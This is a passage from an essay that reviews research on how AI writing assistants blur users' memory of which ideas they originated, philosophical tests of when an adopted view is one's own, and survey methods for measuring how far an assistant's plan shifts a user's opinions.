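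Zindulka and colleagues argue that such clues can't account for the results. People in other studies identify AI-written text only 50 to 55% of the time, whereas these participants were right about the sentences roughly 80 to 90% of the time. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because recognising your own writing is easier than judging a stranger's, and most participants were regular AI users, who tend to be better at spotting AI text. The experiment would have separated the two explanations better if some participants had seen only the keywords.

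The distinction may not matter much in everyday use. People usually return to a finished letter or plan, not the notes behind it, so they too rely mainly on the wording.

Some of the false claims may also have been partly justified. A participant could have told the chatbot that buildings should withstand storms and then pasted its phrase "resilient infrastructure" into the box. The researchers would have counted the idea as made with AI, but the participant could reasonably have called it theirs. Claiming to have come up with it "on my own" would still have been inaccurate, though less so than it appears from the percentages.

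These rates are far higher than the one in eight that Perfect and Stark found, but the two tests are hard to compare. Perfect and Stark's participants had to recall ideas unaided and could leave out any they were unsure of. Zindulka and colleagues showed participants each sentence and made them choose a source whenever they recognised it.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

Participants were somewhat less confident whenever AI had been involved, so they may have sensed that these cases were harder. But their confidence fell by only about five or six points, while their accuracy fell by 13 to 55 percentage points.

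Confidence can still be useful if people feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong. When participants had produced both the idea and the sentence themselves, they were 10.6 points more confident in their correct answers about whose idea it was than in their incorrect ones. When AI had helped with both, the gap was 5.0 points. When the participant had supplied one and the AI the other, there was no significant gap, so a participant's certainty that an idea was theirs was not a reliable sign that they were right.

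Participants also overestimated how accurately they had identified sources overall, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on ideas were not significantly more accurate than the others. Participants had no chat log or display showing who wrote what, but people who feel sure of the source have little reason to check one.

### A model of forgetting and guessing

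A correct answer can come from memory or a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each step.

In the model, a person first recognises an item or fails to. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability *s*. If they don't remember the source, they guess "with AI" with probability *g* and "on my own" with probability 1 − *g*. For ideas, the researchers estimated *s* at 0.39 and *g* at 0.43. People therefore remembered the source of about two in five of the ideas they recognised, and when they guessed, they chose "on my own" slightly more often than "with AI".

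To claim an AI-supported idea, a person must forget its source and then guess "on my own". The probability of this is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *g*) = 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.35.

So the model implies that people would claim as their own about 35% of the AI-supported ideas they recognised. The probability of the opposite mistake, crediting AI with an idea of their own, is 0.61 × 0.43, or about 26%.

People's bias toward claiming ideas as their own explains little of the 35%. If they had guessed without bias (*g* = 0.5), they would still have claimed 30.5% of the AI-supported ideas. In the model, most false claims come from people forgetting the source and then guessing at close to even odds.

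For the sentences, *s* was 0.62 and *g* was 0.60. People remembered the source more often, and when they forgot it they tended to credit AI. By the same calculation, they would claim as their own about 15% of the AI-supported sentences they recognised, and credit AI with about 23% of the sentences that were theirs. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea feels like a thought, which people assume is theirs, while a smooth sentence feels like something a chatbot would write.

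The model fits the data too poorly for anyone to rely on these percentages in a particular case. It gives each person a single value of *s* and a single value of *g* for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence. The 35% is therefore an average over two very different situations, in which people actually claimed 62.3% and 20.7% of the ideas. The researchers first modelled answers about ideas and sentences together, but couldn't reproduce how closely the two were linked. They then used separate models, which matched the average answers fairly well but failed a test of how answers varied together. The researchers describe the estimates as summaries of average behaviour.

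### Who gets credit for the added details

When AI had elaborated a participant's own idea, as in the example of the empty shops, participants mostly remembered that the idea was theirs, but they credited it to AI in 36% of cases. They made this mistake with fewer than 8% of the ideas they had written up themselves. People who have AI elaborate their ideas may therefore mistake those ideas for AI's. Zindulka and colleagues point out that such people could lose credit they deserve by declaring their own ideas AI-generated.

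These participants credited their own starting idea to another source. The user made the reverse mistake about the car-free street, claiming a proposal that the assistant had added. The experiment can't show whether people make the user's mistake, because participants weren't asked about additions.

One participant, for example, had to suggest how students could divide the work on a group essay fairly, and wrote "each writes a paragraph". The AI-supported sentence added that this would ensure equal contribution and help the group produce a cohesive essay. Both added claims are doubtful, because some paragraphs take far more research than others and essays with several authors often aren't cohesive.

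A week later, the correct answers were that the idea was the participant's own and that they had written the sentence with AI. Someone could give both answers and still believe they had always thought the method would ensure equal contribution, remembering AI as having only put their view into words. A participant could therefore score perfectly in this experiment and still be wrong about where every added commitment came from.

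Existing research doesn't clearly predict which mistake people would make about the source of details an assistant adds to their idea. Stark and Perfect's 2006 result suggests that people won't claim details they merely received. But these details belong to an idea the person did produce, so they might remember the effort of producing it and think they produced the details too. The guessing patterns don't give a clear prediction either, because an added reason is partly a thought and partly wording. Even if people remember the source correctly, their attitudes could still shift.

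### Taking credit without forgetting

People also put their names to AI text when they know where it came from. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Each participant wrote one postcard themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-generated one, chose another from three AI versions, and accepted a fourth as the AI wrote it. The website had an empty field for the author's name.

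Participants generally said that the AI-generated postcards should belong more to the AI than to them. Yet for each of the three methods that involved AI, only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author, and most gave only their own name. They did this shortly after producing the postcards, so they probably hadn't forgotten the AI's part. Some called the AI a tool for expressing what the writer wants to say. Others worried that friends would be offended if they learned that the writer hadn't bothered to compose the message.

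A second experiment compared AI with a supposed human ghostwriter. The researchers gave 96 participants two AI-generated postcards each, but told them that a person called Sasha had written one. This time, participants chose the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha, and they credited the AI in 73.9% of cases and Sasha in 82.3%. They also felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought AI had written it. One participant argued for crediting people because "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

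About a fifth of people named the AI when given an empty field, compared with nearly three-quarters when given a list. The experiments differed in other ways, but the form probably made a large difference, because the list reminded people that they could name the AI. A missing credit is therefore weak evidence that someone believes they wrote the text. Postcards are also a special case, since the name at the bottom usually identifies the sender, and people don't expect the sender of a printed birthday card to have written the verse.

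Draxler and colleagues ran these experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, before most people had used a chatbot, so habits may have changed since. Newer research cited in *AnchoredAI* (Singh et al., 2025) also found that people recognised what AI had contributed to their writing but consistently gave it less credit than a human collaborator. How much credit they gave depended on the type of contribution, who had taken the initiative and their own values.

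Professionals who use AI often insist that they remain in charge. Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026), in *Who's driving?*, analysed interviews published by the AI company Anthropic with 125 people in creative work, including novelists, musicians and designers. An AI interviewer asked them how they used AI and then who made the creative decisions. Many described handing over much of the work, but then said things like "I am fully in charge".

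The researchers gave 120 of the interviews to nine experienced professionals from similar fields, leaving out the part about who made the decisions. On average, these raters credited AI with 32% of the idea development and 24% of the authorship. Vintar and colleagues suspect self-deception, driven by a wish to stay in control, but describe their evidence as weak. The raters never saw the finished work, and only one person rated each field. The design rater gave AI no authorship, reasoning that it can't legally be an author.

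The two sets of answers don't necessarily conflict. A person can get a third of their ideas from an assistant and still decide which ones to use, as an editor does with a writer's suggestions. One photographer described a client who wanted red tape and an embroidered heart added to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI generated both, and with some rewording of the prompts, the job took 15 minutes instead of hours. A rater put AI's share of both the ideas and the authorship at 90 out of 100, while the photographer claimed to be making most of the creative decisions. They could reach such different answers without either misremembering anything, because the photographer had controlled the process and the AI had made the images, although the idea for the heart came from the client.

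## When an elaborated idea counts as the user's own

The photographer and the rater could have agreed on every fact about who did what and still disagreed about whose picture it was. The same is true of opinions. Suppose the user with the empty shops now favours a tax on vacant premises. A critic could argue in five steps that this view is really the assistant's:

1. The user's idea left open who should pay to bring the shops back, or answered that question only loosely.
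2. The model answered it from its own defaults, meaning the answers it gives when nothing in the request points elsewhere.
3. The user accepted the answer without weighing alternatives.
4. The user now holds the answer as their own view.
5. So on the question of who should pay, the view is the model's.

The critic claims this whether the tax replaced a vague answer, such as a feeling that the council should pay, or only answered a question that was still open.

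### Was there a view to displace?

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) discusses evidence that people often construct preferences only when asked for them. He introduces it with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view fits people's preferences when decisions are complex or unfamiliar.

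In one experiment he describes, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and two-thirds chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people have to choose, saving more lives is easy to defend, whereas filling in a number makes them trade lives against money. Neither method obviously reveals what the public wants.

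In related experiments, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Economists who suspected a flaw in the psychologists' methods tried larger stakes and clearer instructions, but these reversals persisted. The reversals eventually disappeared in markets where people made the decision repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent, conditions that rarely apply when someone forms a view about vacant shops.

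In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed how an arbitrary first answer can lead to an orderly set of preferences. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the students knew which product they preferred even though they didn't know what either was worth to them.

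The first offer people considered affected their price even when they knew exactly what they were pricing. In a second experiment, participants listened to an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample of it.

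Ariely and colleagues suggest that people hold a range of acceptable values rather than a single one. A shopper might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her preferences don't determine whether she should buy either bottle. But once she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she has to value the rare one at more than that. Her later answers follow from the first, and together they look as if they came from stable preferences.

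The user with the empty shops may be in the same position. They would reject demolishing the high street or doing nothing, but they might accept either taxing landlords or giving them grants. The assistant proposes the tax, and the user agrees. If someone later suggests a higher rate for shops empty for five years, the user will probably agree again, because it follows from what they already accepted. After a few such answers, they seem to have a considered position on property owners. The consistency of a user's answers is therefore weak evidence that they held the view before the assistant replied.

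Arbitrary numbers probably sway people less than the keyboard prices suggest. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement and finds a large effect overall, but the preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random. These results offer little reassurance about an assistant's proposal, though, because it comes with reasons and sounds sensible, unlike a random number.

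The first premise is therefore probably true for the vacancy tax, and the assistant answered an open question. It may still have made the decision, because when a person would accept any of several answers, whoever proposes one first has a good chance of determining which one they end up with.

Slovic and two colleagues drew a related lesson for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland. They argued that respondents don't already have a figure in mind, so survey designers should work "as architects" who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made a similar point about medicine. If a patient's preference between treatments takes shape during the consultation, the doctor can't simply present the facts and leave the decision to the patient, because the presentation helps to form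 the preference. MacLean wanted doctors to help form it consciously and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rules for doing so. By the same reasoning, an assistant's developers should take more care with users whose preferences are unformed.

The parking is different because the user has wanted it for years, and knows this as surely as the students knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball. A plan that ends that wish displaces a preference the user already had.

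### Accepting the first answer

The second premise is easy to support for the vacancy tax, since nothing in the user's message pointed to landlords. But the user might have found the same proposal in a newspaper, so the model's contribution was to choose it over other proposals.

The fact that the user left the plan unedited can't establish the third premise. Even if the user did skim it, the premise proves less than it seems to, because people seldom weigh alternatives to the ideas they think of unaided. If the user had thought of the vacancy tax while driving home past the boarded-up windows, they might have adopted it just as quickly, and nobody would have said it wasn't theirs.

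A thought that occurs to someone on the drive home grows out of what they know and care about, including the trouble they had finding a space, so they are unlikely to think of a car-free street. The model's proposal hasn't been filtered through their experience, so accepting it without a second look is still riskier than accepting their own first thought.

### Is the user wrong about their view, or has it changed?

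The fourth premise is that the user now holds the view. In choice blindness experiments, participants defended answers they had never given, which might seem to cast doubt on this premise. Philosophers interpret those results in two ways.

Suppose a participant marked 80 on the scale, was shown 25 as their answer, and defended 25. On the choice-error interpretation, they still hold their original view but are mistaken about what it is. On the choice-change interpretation, the false answer has given them a new view, which they report correctly. Their only mistake is thinking they have always held it.

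Dominic Lopes argued in 2014 that choice change is the better account of the experiment with faces. On his account, participants come to prefer a face because they believe they chose it, so their reasons fit the preference they now have. This is plausible. People normally accept what others sincerely say they prefer, and a conflicting earlier answer isn't enough to overrule it, since people change their minds outside the laboratory too. Later choices and answers in the Lund experiments also tended to follow the new preference.

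Some of the evidence fits the error interpretation better. Some participants gave explanations that fitted only the face they had first chosen, so part of that preference must have survived. The political answers moved only part of the way to the false mark, which suggests that many participants ended up somewhere between the two views. If some people register a swap without reporting it, neither interpretation describes them.

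The two interpretations call for different remedies. Someone who is in error needs a reminder of what they think, but if their view has changed, a reminder can only give them a reason to decide again. With an assistant, a changed view is usually more likely, because nobody has told the user that they proposed the car-free street themselves. When they argue for it at the public meeting, they are right about what they now want, even though they are wrong that the idea came to them on holiday.

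The fourth premise is therefore true of this user, which is a problem for the critic's argument. A view that someone sincerely holds, defends and acts on is theirs in at least one ordinary sense.

### Four tests of ownership

The critic needs a further premise about ownership to reach the conclusion, perhaps that a view belongs to whoever supplied it unless its holder weighed it first. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy, or self-government, have proposed several such rules, mostly for desires and values rather than opinions.

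The simplest test is whether an idea originated with the person who holds it, but nearly everyone's views fail that test. Everyone takes their values from parents, teachers and books. As Christman (1991) writes in *Autonomy and Personal History*, "no person is self-made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) therefore frames the problem as how to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it, and calls the distinction extremely elusive.

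Another possible test is that a view counts as the user's only if it follows from what they said. This is the right test for what the user asked the assistant to do, but a poor one for what they believe. It would exclude the wish for parking, which the user had but didn't type, and every opinion that anyone has come to hold by changing their mind during a conversation.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that doesn't depend on where a desire came from. People have desires about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts who give in to the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it, while the other never considers whether he wants to have it. When the first addict takes the drug, he acts on a craving that is literally his but that he has disowned. On this account, a desire is fully a person's own when they want it to be the one that moves them. The vacancy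 tax and the car-free street would both become the user's as soon as the user wholeheartedly endorsed them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two objections to this approach. The first is that "identifying" with a desire could mean only admitting that one has it, which an addict can do, or it could mean approving of it, but people have faults that are undoubtedly theirs and that they don't approve of. The second, which applies directly to AI assistants, is that an outside influence that can shape what someone wants can also shape what they think about wanting it, so the endorsement needs checking, and then so does the check. When an assistant recommends a car-free street, it also explains why a sensible resident would want one, and the user then judges the proposal by standards that came with it.

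Gerald Dworkin's early work tried to avoid this problem by requiring independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he held that identifying with a motive isn't enough if others have influenced that identification "in decisive ways". This leaves open which influences are decisive. Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes his revised view, which includes the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. Almost every user has that capacity, so having it doesn't distinguish users who exercised it when the plan arrived from those who didn't.

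Christman looks at how the desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. People are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

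We can apply these conditions by imagining that we tell the user how each proposal got into the plan. The assistant proposed the tax because people who write about high streets often recommend one, and a slightly different request might have produced grants for landlords. The user may well reply that the tax still seems fair. The car-free street is harder to accept, because it replaced a wish the user had held for many years, and did so in a few minutes when the user was busy judging other proposals. Many people would object to losing a conviction that way.

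| Test | Vacancy tax | Car-free street |
|---|---|---|
| Causal origin | The assistant's | The assistant's |
| Implication from what the user said | Not the user's | Not the user's |
| Reflective endorsement | The user's, if they stand by it | The user's, if they stand by it |
| Acceptable history | Probably the user's | Doubtful, because the user would probably have resisted |

The last row depends on whether we imagine the user resisting at the start or months later. On the day of the first message, they would have protested about the parking. After six months of campaigning for a car-free street, they may be glad they changed their mind. Since Christman's conditions concern how a desire develops, the earlier reaction should carry weight, but people are bad at reconstructing it. In the 2023 Cornell experiment, the assistant affected what participants remembered thinking beforehand. Christman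 acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that requiring self-reflection seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Christman also left open whether his account extends to beliefs. The view that landlords should pay is partly a preference about fairness, but it also depends on the belief that high rents keep the shops empty. If the shops are empty because a new retail park has drawn the customers away, the user is mistaken, even if the view passes a test of ownership.

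Mele notes that Christman's conditions require only that people reflect rationally on how a desire developed, and he welcomes Christman's later suggestion that they must also be minimally rational now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele requires that people be able to reflect critically on their desires and change them as a result. Other accounts in the encyclopedia require that motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons.

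These additions allow for a view that starts badly and improves. Suppose a landlord tells the public meeting that she has advertised her shop for two years, at a falling rent, and had no enquiries. One user proposes an exemption for owners who are genuinely trying to let. Another can only repeat the plan's paragraph about high rents. The first user has begun to govern the view, wherever it came from, while the second is still passing on the assistant's answer.

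A historical test with this addition seems the most plausible of the four. Under it, people can own ideas they didn't originate, and it explains why losing the parking without noticing is worse than gaining the tax. It also allows the critic's conclusion to be true when the plan arrives but stop being true by the end of the year.

### Putting a vague thought into words

All these tests assume that a person's view exists separately from the words for it, which some philosophers deny. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood described a person who feels disturbed but can't say what the feeling is, and who finds out only by expressing it. If vague opinions work in the same way, the user who typed one sentence about the shops had no finished opinion at that point, and there may be no exact answer to whether the plan matches what they had in mind.

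Collingwood thought that other people's words could serve this purpose. He argued that a reader who understands a poem expresses their own feelings in the poet's words, which become the reader's words too. This is a good defence of the user who reads the plan and says, "Yes, that's what I meant." But Collingwood also distinguished describing a feeling, which puts it under a general heading such as anger, from expressing it, which brings out what is particular about it. A list of measures that would suit any town is closer to a description. The user learns from it what kind of concern they have, but perhaps nothing about why these particular shops bothered them.

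Charles Taylor made a similar claim about values in his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* When people put what matters to them into words, the wording changes what they are trying to describe. Someone who decides that their unease about the high street is anger at landlords may become angrier at landlords. Taylor still thought the wording should be faithful to the person's sense of what is important, even though much of that sense isn't yet in words and so can't be compared with the wording directly.

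A faithful articulation of the user's idea is therefore hard to distinguish from one the user merely adopted. The user's feeling that the words fit is poor evidence, because words that reshape a feeling will seem to fit it afterwards. Reactions the user had before seeing the plan are better evidence. For example, the user might have stopped shopping in town when the car park behind the bank closed, and been sorry when the hardware shop went but not when the betting shop did. "I want useful shops that I can get to" explains both reactions, while "landlords are too greedy" explains neither, however readily the user agrees with it. The user should also still prefer a faithful articulation after seeing alternatives, and it should help them decide new cases, such as whether they would welcome a charity shop.

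In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to double the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy suggests doubling the sides, then sees that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together, draws a diagonal across each, and asks about the tilted square they enclose. The boy sees that it contains half of each original square, which makes eight square feet. Socrates claims that he only asked questions and taught the boy nothing.

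Socrates supplied the diagonals, which the boy would probably never have thought of, but the boy could check what they showed. He had already given up two wrong answers when he saw what followed from them, and if Socrates had drawn the wrong line, the boy could have caught the mistake by counting. His ability to reject the diagonals matters more than where they came from. Even so, Socrates compares the boy's new opinions to a dream, and says he will have knowledge only after more questioning, in many different ways.

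A user can't check an opinion about a high street against a diagram, so an assistant can more easily supply the opinion while appearing to draw it out. Asking "Shouldn't landlords pay their fair share?", for example, supplies an opinion in the form of a question. The user can, however, check a proposal against their memories of the town and their sense of what bothers them about it. Questions that send the user back to these draw out a view, whereas the user can accept a finished plan without consulting them. The boy's confusion was also useful because, as Socrates points out, he wouldn't have looked for the answer while he believed he already knew it. A user who gets a complete plan within seconds may never go through that confusion.

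### Editors, speechwriters and friends

People got help with their ideas long before AI. An editor tells a novelist what her third chapter is really about, and speechwriters give politicians whole arguments. A friend hears someone say one sentence about empty shops and replies, "You mean the landlords are the problem." Few people would say the resulting ideas belong to the helper.

This objection defeats any version of the critic's argument that relies on origin alone. Christman even argues that people can govern themselves by letting some unusual process form their choices, provided their wish for this is itself autonomous. A politician who hires a speechwriter and a busy user who tells an assistant to pick any reasonable plan both fit this description. But that user has decided to delegate, and most people who type a vague sentence haven't.

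Human helpers also work under conditions that assistants often lack. A politician can pick a speechwriter who shares their outlook, and has to answer questions about the speech afterwards. An editor usually starts from a draft that contains the writer's own answers. The friend is the closest parallel because they also hear only one sentence, but a friend might well add, "I thought you wanted more parking." An assistant that can draw on earlier conversations might do the same, but the one in the example had only the message.

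Scale by itself makes no difference to whether one user's view is their own. If the vacancy tax can become the user's when a single friend suggests it, it can still do so when a million other people receive the same suggestion. Scale matters more to the council, which may treat residents' letters as separate judgements. When answers are correlated, statisticians estimate how many independent ones they are worth with the formula

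*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of answers and *ρ* is the average correlation between any two of them. If 200 residents write about a vacancy tax and *ρ* is only 0.05, their letters are worth about 18 independent ones. The 0.05 is purely illustrative, and residents who read the same newspaper would also produce correlated letters. But councillors can read the newspaper too, whereas they can't see which letters began with the same assistant.

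Shared defaults can also affect individual users indirectly. People often discover what they have overlooked by talking to someone who started with a different idea. If the neighbour has asked the same assistant, she may well have a plan about landlords too, and each will take the other's agreement as confirmation. The user is then less likely to hear the alternative that would have made them resist.

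Not knowing who is giving the advice makes a more direct difference. Someone who hears about the vacancy tax from a friend may know that the friend is in a dispute with a landlord, and can discount the advice. Users have little comparable knowledge of a model, and most participants in the Cornell experiments didn't notice even a deliberate bias. Readers of an unsigned leaflet have the same problem, but an AI assistant also responds to the user's own half-formed idea and offers to finish it.

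Human helpers have drawbacks too. A friend may have a stake in the outcome or take offence when the user rejects the idea, and few friends would willingly argue for the tax, then for grants, then for a bigger car park. An assistant will do this whenever the user asks, but a user who believes the plan already matches what they meant has little reason to ask.

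## How to measure whether an intention was replaced

When a user answers yes to "Is this what you meant?", they endorse the assistant's plan, but the assistant may still have misunderstood them. The plan may contradict a view they held before reading it, and they would have to remember that view to notice the change.

People often don't notice that their answers have changed. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 965 students, in which many of those who answered a question differently the second time said their opinion had stayed the same.

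The question also presents the plan as the user's own, which makes a yes more likely. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, had 99 Americans estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each estimate beside another person's and could revise their own. For one country, the researchers presented the participant's real estimate as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. The 76 people who didn't report noticing the swap moved only 39% of the way from the arbitrary number towards their real estimate. In three further experiments with similar swaps, participants moved 22 to 29% of the way. The label "your answer" therefore influenced participants more than their memory of their own thinking, although few of them probably cared much about life expectancy in Brazil.

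### Record the user's view first

A researcher can avoid relying on memory by asking for the user's view before the assistant replies. The user marks, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that owners of empty shops should pay a tax. They answer again after reading the plan, and once more a week or a month later. Raters who don't know who wrote the plan place it on the same scale. The pull of the plan is then

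pull = (later view − first view) ÷ (AI's view − first view).

Suppose the user marks 50 at first, the raters place the plan at 80, and the user marks 62 a month later. The pull is (62 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40, so the user has moved 40% of the way to the plan's position. A pull of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the user has adopted the plan's position.

The user's answers might have shifted anyway, for instance because the local paper ran a story about absentee landlords. A control group therefore answers the same questions on the same dates without seeing a plan. If its answers shift 3 points in the same direction, the corrected pull is (12 − 3) ÷ 30 = 0.30.

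Psychologists call this ratio the weight of advice, and have used it mainly to study how people revise numerical estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. A pull of 0.30 or 0.40 would be ordinary, and wouldn't by itself suggest that the assistant had overridden the user. But the usual experiment measures the revision straight away, so the same pull a month later would be more striking.

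The ratio is erratic when the user starts close to the plan's position. Someone who goes from 78 to 82 after reading a plan at 80 has a pull of 2, though they may only have been careless with the slider. Trouche and colleagues excluded cases in which the final answer fell outside the range between the first answer and the advice. That exclusion is reasonable for estimates of life expectancy, but here it would remove users who disliked the plan so much that they moved away from it.

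It is safer to estimate one pull for the whole group, by fitting a line that relates each user's movement to their initial distance from the plan, because users who started close to the plan then have little influence on the result. Liu and Sinchaisri (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026) also fitted weights to a group, using a forecasting game with 69 participants. When participants received recommendations from two AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement. Random error can still create some apparent pull, because a user who marks 40 by mistake will probably mark something higher next time. To see how large this error is, the researcher can measure the control group's distance from the same plan, which its members never saw.

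The same average can also come from very different reactions, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. An average pull of 0.40 could mean that every user moved 40% of the way to the plan's position, or that 40% of users adopted that position and the rest ignored it. Far more people may have had a view replaced in the second case. Researchers should therefore report how individual users moved as well as the average.

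Even for an individual, the pull can be the same whether the plan filled in a missing view or replaced an existing one. One user might mark 50 because they have never thought about vacancy taxes, and another because they have weighed both sides and found them equal. If the plan moves both to 62, it has given the first user a view and shifted the second user's considered judgement. The first survey should therefore ask whether users have made up their minds, and let them say that they have no view.

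### Recording a view may anchor it

Asking people for their view can lead them to form one and then defend it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Some gave their own estimate and then saw five other people's. The others saw six people's estimates but didn't know which food they were for, so they couldn't form their own. Students who had given an estimate kept it unchanged in 52.5% of cases, while the others adopted the first estimate on their list in only 12.3%.

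In a second study, with 89 students, nobody gave an estimate in advance. Those who knew the food still gave answers further from the average of the six estimates than those who didn't. So forming a view seems to make people discount other views, even if they never write it down. Recording a wish the user already has, such as the wish for parking, may therefore do little harm. The greater risk is in asking about things they have never considered, because the survey may prompt them to form a view that they then hold on to when they see the plan.

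Evidence from political surveys suggests that the distortion is usually small. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared surveys that measured opinions before and after an experimental treatment with surveys that measured them only afterwards. Across six experiments, asking first made the results more precise and didn't noticeably change them. Jordan and colleagues then tested this on 13,163 American adults and found that asking first slightly but consistently weakened the effects of treatments such as telling participants that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget.

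Clifford and colleagues still recommend asking for opinions beforehand in most studies because it makes the results more precise. They estimate that a study that needs about 1,000 people to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would need only 200 to 600 if it also measured opinions beforehand. But most people already have some feeling about foreign aid, and the distortion from asking first could be larger for a question as unfamiliar as a vacancy tax. A researcher can check for this by recording the views of a random half of the users beforehand and comparing the two halves later.

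### Give similar users rival plans

If users had already decided who should pay, they should reject a plan that conflicts with that decision. To test this, a researcher randomly gives people who typed nearly the same vague idea one of two incompatible plans. One plan taxes the owners of empty shops, and the other gives them grants and rules out a tax. Each user then says whether the plan expresses what they want.

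Suppose 80% of the users shown the tax plan endorse it, and 70% of those shown the grants plan endorse that one. Because the researcher assigned the plans at random, each percentage estimates the rate for all users, including those who saw the other plan. So about 20% of all users would refuse the tax plan and about 30% would refuse the grants plan. Even if these are entirely different people, they make up only about 50% of users, so at least about half would have endorsed whichever plan they were shown.

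In general, if *a* and *b* are the two endorsement rates, the share who would endorse either plan is at least

*a* + *b* − 1.

The true share could be higher, because some people might refuse both plans. It can't exceed the lower of the two rates, so in this example it lies between 50% and 70%.

The calculation assumes that users react only to the plan they receive and haven't heard about the other one. Both groups must answer the same question, and the two plans must be incompatible. If the grants plan didn't rule out a tax, a user could consistently want both. The rates are estimates, so with 200 users in each group, the 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the two rates add up to 100% or less, the formula gives no useful minimum, but some users may still have lacked a settled view.

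A high minimum shows that many users' intentions were too unsettled to determine which plan they would endorse, but it doesn't show that either plan replaced an intention. Some of these users may never have thought about who should pay, and others may not have minded. A user who had always favoured grants might also have been persuaded by the argument for the tax plan, but the researcher can't identify such a user from the endorsement rates. To find replacement, the researcher needs an earlier record of the user favouring grants and a later one of the same user favouring the tax.

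Showing every user both plans in turn would reveal directly who endorses both, but the first plan can affect the response to the second. Someone who has just agreed that landlords are to blame will read the grants plan differently. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines this problem, called carryover. If carryover differs by δ between the two orders, an estimate that combines both rounds is off by δ/2.

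Researchers often test for carryover and proceed if they find none, but Liu and Zhang show that the test easily misses it. When they subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers in a real experiment with a three-point scale, the test still detected nothing. They still favour giving people both treatments when researchers can justify assuming equal carryover, and they advise reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the result. Equal carryover is hard to defend for rival plans, because the first plan's lasting influence is what the researcher wants to study. Giving each user only one plan avoids the problem.

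### Audit the added commitments

A commitment audit can show which parts of a plan a user takes on, which a single scale can't. Two people compare the user's message with the plan and list every commitment the plan adds. A week later, without seeing the plan, the user describes in their own words what the town should do. The auditors mark which of the added commitments the user restates, and the user then says where each of those came from. The table shows possible results for a longer version of the plan with seven added commitments.

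| Added commitment | Restated a week later? | Where the user says it came from |
|---|---|---|
| High rents keep the shops empty | Yes | Their own idea |
| Owners of vacant premises should pay a tax | Yes | Their own idea |
| The tax should start after a year | No | |
| Start-ups should get cheap leases | Yes | The assistant |
| The main street should close to cars | Yes | Their own idea |
| The council should publish a list of owners | No | |
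| The tax should pay for street events | No | |

The audit gives two fractions:

retention = commitments restated ÷ commitments added = 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

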